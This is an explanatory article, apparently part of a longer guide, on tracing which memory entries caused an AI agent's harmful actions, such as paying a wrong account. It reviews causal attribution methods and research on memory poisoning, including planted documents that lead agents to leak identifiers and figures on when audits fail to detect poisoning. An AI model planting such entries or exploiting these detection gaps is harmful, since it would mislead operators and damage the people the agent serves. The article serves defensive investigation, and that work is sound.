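Necessity is the right measure for explaining a payment that has already happened, but an operator who finds copies of the same note in other agents' memories needs the *probability of sufficiency*. *From Plausible to Causal* (2026) defines this as the chance that introducing the cause would produce the outcome in a case where neither was present. With the original rates and no confounding, this probability is between 50% and 61%.

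### Two notes that were each enough

Suppose the agent's memory contains two notes with the wrong account number, and the agent always pays the wrong account if it has either one. Deleting one note changes nothing because the other remains, so each scores zero in a deletion test, even though deleting both would have made the payment correct. This problem is called *overdetermination*. A correct record can also hide the effect of a false one. Jiang and colleagues found that a false record did far less damage when another record held the correct fact.

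*HANSARD* (2026), a design for investigating failures in groups of agents, deals with the same problem. When several agents can do the same harmful work, suppressing any one of them has almost no effect, so investigators also suppress them in groups. For memory, *group deletion* means removing both notes and replaying the request. This measures the full effect of the pair, but not how the notes share it. To find that out, investigators can put each note back alone. If the error returns each time, either note is enough to cause it.

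Twenty entries can form more than a million groups, so an operator can't test them all. A sensible first test is the group of all entries that contain the wrong number or came from the notice.

The *Shapley value*, which comes from game theory, divides the total effect among the entries. It adds them to an empty memory in every possible order and averages what each entry contributes:

$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\text{orders}} \left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right]$

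Here $n$ is the number of entries, $S$ is the set added before entry $i$, and $v$ is the rate of wrong payments. Whichever of the two notes comes first contributes 1 and the other contributes 0, so each gets ½. Both notes get a nonzero score, but each would also get ½ if the agent made the mistake only when it had both. Copying a note also lowers each copy's score. Five identical notes would get 0.2 each, and a ranking could place all five below a less harmful note that exists only once.

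Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl developed an account of *actual causation*, which concerns what caused a particular event. Halpern's *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) revises the definition so that a set of facts is a cause if changing them would change the outcome while some other facts stay as they actually were, and no smaller set would do. Here the pair of notes is the cause, and each note is "part of a cause". Halpern observes that what we ordinarily call causes are often such parts. Under the two earlier versions, each note counts as a cause by itself.

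Keeping other facts as they were is especially useful when one note is a backup for another. Suppose the search tool returned note A and would have returned note B only if A had been missing. If the operator deletes A from the store, the search returns B and the agent still pays the wrong account. If the operator instead removes A from the retrieved text and keeps B out, as it was in the actual session, the error disappears. This shows that A was a cause of the payment, even though B would have led to the same error if A had been missing.

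| Method | Either note is enough | Both notes are necessary | Agent used A, with B as backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete one note from the store | 0 for each | 1 for each | 0 for each |
| Delete both notes | 1 for the pair | 1 for the pair | 1 for the pair |
| Shapley value | ½ for each | ½ for each | ½ for each |
| Halpern's revised definition | The pair is the cause | Each note is a cause | A is a cause, B is not |

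Halpern's definition gives the most informative verdicts for explaining a single payment, but it requires a causal model detailed enough to include what the agent retrieved. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) proposes a rival definition that gives a different verdict from Halpern's on only one of the examples it compares, and Halpern accepts that the revised definition gets that example wrong. An operator should therefore report the replay results with any verdict based on them.

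*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (2026) adapts the idea to uncertain outcomes by replacing the suspected causes with randomly drawn alternatives. An alternative can match the original value, which weakens the measured effect. The same would happen if an operator replaced a bad note with one from another run and both notes contained the same wrong number.

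### Auditing a memory with many false entries

Tan, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *MemAudit*, tested a way to find the responsible entries after an attack. They started from harmful outputs and assumed that the auditor did not know which entries the attacker had planted. For each entry $m_i$ that the agent had retrieved, they deleted it, replayed the request and calculated

$CMIS(m_i) = h(q, y) - h(q, y_{-i})$

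where $q$ is the request, $y$ is the original output, $y_{-i}$ is the output without the entry, and $h$ is 1 for a harmful output and 0 for a harmless one. They added up the scores over all the harmful outputs.

Their other signal comes from a graph of the whole memory store, which links entries with similar meanings. A language model trained to detect contradictions marks linked entries that contradict each other, and these entries score highly. Tan and colleagues gave the deletion score a weight of 0.6 and the graph score 0.4, deleted the highest-ranked entries and ran the tasks again.

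The table shows how often the attack still succeeded on GPT-4o. In the question-answering task, 20% of the memory entries were malicious and caused wrong answers. In the shopping task, 15% were malicious and led the agent to buy a particular product.

| Basis for deletion | Question answering | Shopping |
|---|---|---|
| No deletion | 70% | 83% |
| Random choice | 74% | 87% |
| Frequency of retrieval | 67% | 69% |
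| Contradiction with the nearest entries | 58% | 78% |
| Graph score alone | 46% | 47% |
| Deletion score alone | 32% | 48% |
| Both scores | 0% | 0% |

Deleting random entries did not help, which is good evidence that the chosen entries jointly caused the harm. The evidence about any single entry is weaker. A contradiction between two entries doesn't show that either affected the output. The deletion score also counts chance changes as effects, because there is no control replay with the memory intact.

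The method stopped working when the share of malicious entries was only slightly higher. On question answering, the attack still succeeded 60% of the time after auditing when 25% of entries were malicious, and 90% of the time when half were. On the shopping task, it succeeded 87% of the time when 24% were malicious. Tan and colleagues explain that malicious entries begin to support one another, so deleting one has little effect, and that entries that agree no longer stand out in the graph. At that point, the researchers recommend restoring an earlier version of the memory or cleaning all of it.

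The perfect scores may also be hard to reproduce on a new system. With a weight of 0.4 on the deletion score, 34% of the question-answering attacks still succeeded, and at 0.8, 29% did. Only a weight of 0.6 stopped them all, and Tan and colleagues compared the weights on the same tasks they used for their main results. They also report both 10% and 0% for DeepSeek at the same level of contamination.

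### Adding entries instead of deleting them

Another test, from *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, starts from an empty memory. For each candidate entry, it compares the answers the model gives with no memory, with that entry alone, and with an altered copy of it. The agent may use the entry only if it improves the answer and the altered copy does no better.

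For a wrong payment, this kind of test would catch both duplicate notes, because each causes the error by itself. It would miss two notes that are harmful only in combination, but deletion would catch them. An operator who suspects only a few entries can run both tests.

On 87 questions about long conversations, the selection method scored 0.846, about the same as an ordinary similarity search (0.839). It selected none of the 54 planted false entries, while the search selected nearly all of them. But the experiment used labels that marked entries as harmful, and it scored answers against the known correct ones. The interventions alone barely separated false entries from irrelevant ones. False entries lowered the score by an average of 0.033 on a scale from 0 to 1, and irrelevant ones by 0.009. The model rarely answered correctly without any memory, so a false entry could not lower the score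 much.

### When a bad memory looks like a bad model

Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026) studied three agents that write reports together from a shared memory. They planted documents that looked like company policy and led the agents to include identifiers that the reports should have left out. An operator who sees such a report may conclude that the model caused the error and retrain it, leaving the planted document in memory.

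To test whether existing tools would make this mistake, Ahad and colleagues adapted three methods from Who&When, earlier research on finding which agent caused a failure and at what step. They applied each method to 64 failures that the planted documents had caused:

| Adapted method | Blamed memory | Blamed the model | Called memory ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlations in the log | 32 | 32 | 0 |
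| Counterfactual reasoning from the log | 0 | 64 | 0 |
| Reading the agent's reasoning | 0 | 0 | 64 |

Only one of the three methods blamed the model in all 64 failures, although according to the abstract the attribution system as a whole did so. The other two returned labels that mentioned memory, so the scheme allowed that answer, and the failure was a wrong judgement, not simply a missing category. Ahad and colleagues report a probability of about $5 \times 10^{-22}$ that the method would do so badly by chance. This figure adds little because it compares the method with the 53.5% accuracy of Who&When on ordinary failures, where the question was different.

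The paper also offers a proof that a poisoned system and a system with a misaligned model can produce identical logs. The proof replaces the planted document with harmless filler and claims that no field in the logs would reveal the change. But the logs in the paper's model include the retrieved text, which would be different. The agent's reasoning also cited the planted document as an authority in 59 of 65 cases, so a careful reader would have had good reason to investigate that document.

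If the planted document was in the context in every logged session, the logs cannot show whether it caused the model to disclose identifiers. A model that discloses them only because the document tells it to would produce the same logs, including the retrieved text, as one that would disclose them anyway. Even if the model cites the document in its reasoning, the citation could be an excuse for something it would have done regardless. Deleting the document and rerunning the sessions distinguishes the two models, because only the one following the document stops disclosing identifiers. Without this intervention, logs could distinguish them only if they included sessions that lacked the document but were otherwise the same.

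Both situations occurred in the experiment. For 5 of the 70 documents tested, the main model disclosed the identifier just as often without the document, so it would have been wrong to blame memory for those disclosures.

### Deleting until the harm stops

Ahad and colleagues' own test works by intervention:

1. Run the agents three times with the full memory, and stop if the harm doesn't recur in at least two runs.
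2. Delete the most frequently retrieved entry and run the agents three more times.
3. If the harm no longer occurs in most of these runs, name that entry as the cause.
4. Otherwise put the entry back, delete the next one and repeat.

The test found the planted document in 21 of 24 attacks (87.5%) and raised no false alarms in 14 harmless scenarios. The 24 exclude one attack whose harm did not recur. In the three failures, the model kept disclosing patient identifiers after the deletion, which Ahad and colleagues attribute to clinical vocabulary that had built up in memory. Deleting a single entry fails in such cases for the same reason it fails with the duplicate notes.

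With so few scenarios, the 95% interval for the detection rate is about 69% to 96%, and zero false alarms in 14 scenarios is compatible with a true rate as high as 23%. The published result is from the last of six attempts, the first to meet all the criteria the researchers had set. They changed the procedure between attempts, and two of the earlier ones each had a false alarm. The test ends at step 1 if no harm recurs, so harmless scenarios provide little evidence of how often it would flag the wrong entry after a real failure.

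That risk could be substantial for an agent whose behaviour varies. Suppose the agent misbehaves in 90% of runs whichever entry the operator deletes. The chance that at least two of three runs are harmless is then 2.8% for each deletion. After 20 deletions, there is a 43% chance that the test has wrongly flagged at least one entry. Testing the most frequently retrieved entries first reduces this risk, but an operator should still confirm any flagged entry with a larger set of new runs.

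### Losing track of where an entry came from

After finding the responsible entry, an investigator can ask who or what put it there. Some security systems label text from outside the organisation as untrusted. Ahad and colleagues tested one, FIDES, which keeps these labels only until the session ends. When an agent saved a document and retrieved it in the next session, the label was gone in 101 of 110 cases, and the attack succeeded in all 101. The other nine cases showed no harm in either session.

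They then stored the label with the memory entry itself and removed instructions about identifiers from any entry labelled as external. The labels survived in all 110 cases, and the method blocked 107 attacks. It can still miss summaries, because an agent that summarises an external document may save the summary as its own work, with an internal label. An operator tracing a wrong account number would then reach the agent's summary and find no link to the supplier's notice. A source label can narrow down which entries to examine, but it doesn't show that any of them caused the incident.

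### What a record of operations can show

*MEMTRACE* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) traces errors by logging every operation in the memory system, with its inputs and outputs, and connecting them in a graph. A language model starts from the messages most relevant to the failed question and follows the connections until it finds the operation that went wrong, such as an update that overwrote a correct fact.

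They define the operation they look for causally, as the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have led to the right answer, assuming that every later step then worked perfectly. They don't carry out the correction, because replaying everything downstream would take too much computation and later steps might fail for other reasons. Instead, the model judges by reading the record, so its answer is an untested prediction.

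Deng and colleagues compared these predictions with human annotations of 160 failures. With GPT-5.4, the method identified the right operation in 38% of cases. A variant that searches the record by keyword reached 46%, and a model that read the log as one long text reached 19%. On a subset that excluded one of the memory systems, accuracy rose from 44% to 58% when the model also had the relevant source messages and a description of the system. The human annotators also worked from the records, so even perfect agreement would not prove that correcting the named operation would have prevented the failure. The researchers restrict their main analysis to failures with a single decisive fault and describe the diagnoses as "assistive evidence".

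The diagnoses seem useful on average. Deng and colleagues used them to choose which of a memory system's prompts to rewrite, and the system's score rose from 59.1% to 66.7%. Without the diagnoses, rewriting lowered the score to 44.7%. The rewriting was a real intervention, but on the whole system, so it doesn't confirm the explanation of any particular failure.

A complete record can rule out a note as a cause of the payment if no chain of operations connects the two, but finding a chain shows only that the note could have had an effect.

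Patterns across many records can also mislead. Pakhomov and Nijkamp examined a set of attacks on agents and found that 84.9% of the successful ones had arrived in responses from online services. But 84.6% of the test tasks used that route, so the high share is not evidence that the route is especially dangerous. After adjustment for other differences, the data showed no clear effect of the route in either direction.

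Pakhomov and Nijkamp would accept a judgement based on records if researchers had first validated the method on a representative set of cases whose answers were known from replay, and had published its error rate. Otherwise, they want an intervention in the individual case.

### Paired runs with and without memory

In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) compared runs of the same task with and without memory. They collected 355 failures with memory on tasks the agent had solved in all three runs without it. A language model then compared each failed run with a successful one, found where they diverged and looked for a memory entry that could explain the difference.

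In 184 cases, or 52%, the judge traced the failure to an entry the agent had followed. In 70 of these, the entry was wrong. In 41 it was sound but didn't apply to the task, in 45 the agent misused it, and in 28 the agent overlooked a better one. The judge found no link to memory in the other 171 cases.

The successful run was an independent attempt, not a replay of the failed one, so the two could have diverged by chance. When Lee and colleagues reran the agent without memory, it failed 9.7% of the time on tasks it had solved in at least two of its first three attempts. They acknowledge that the judge's labels describe the agent's stated reasoning, not the cause of the outcome.

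*Remembering More, Risking More* includes an optional check that labels a case memory-induced if the run with memory is unsafe and the run without it is safe. One such pair is weak evidence that memory caused the incident. Suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of runs, with or without memory. After an unsafe run with memory, a new run without it will be safe 90% of the time, so the check would label 90% of the incidents memory-induced. The limits on the probability of necessity avoid this error because the lower limit is zero when both rates are 10%.

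Many paired runs are good evidence about memory as a whole, provided the two conditions differ only in memory. But they can't show which entry was responsible. If the judge flags one, the operator can test it by removing only that entry and repeating the task many times.

### Investigating one payment

All of these interventions depend on which records the operator kept. *Agent-Safety Evaluations as Load-Bearing Evidence* (2026) lists six requirements for replaying a decision: the exact model version, the full context including memory, the sampling settings, what any monitoring system had access to, the permissions in force, and enough information to recreate the tools and their effects. If the operator saved only a transcript, a replay may not represent the original session.

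If the saved state is usable, the operator can use the record of operations to list the memory entries that could have affected the payment, then replay the incident with all of them removed. If wrong payments are much less frequent than in control replays, the operator can restore the entries one at a time to see which are enough to cause the error. Deleting them one at a time from the full memory shows which are necessary. If removing them all makes no difference, the wrong number probably reached the agent by another route, and the operator can check the folder and the original conversation next.
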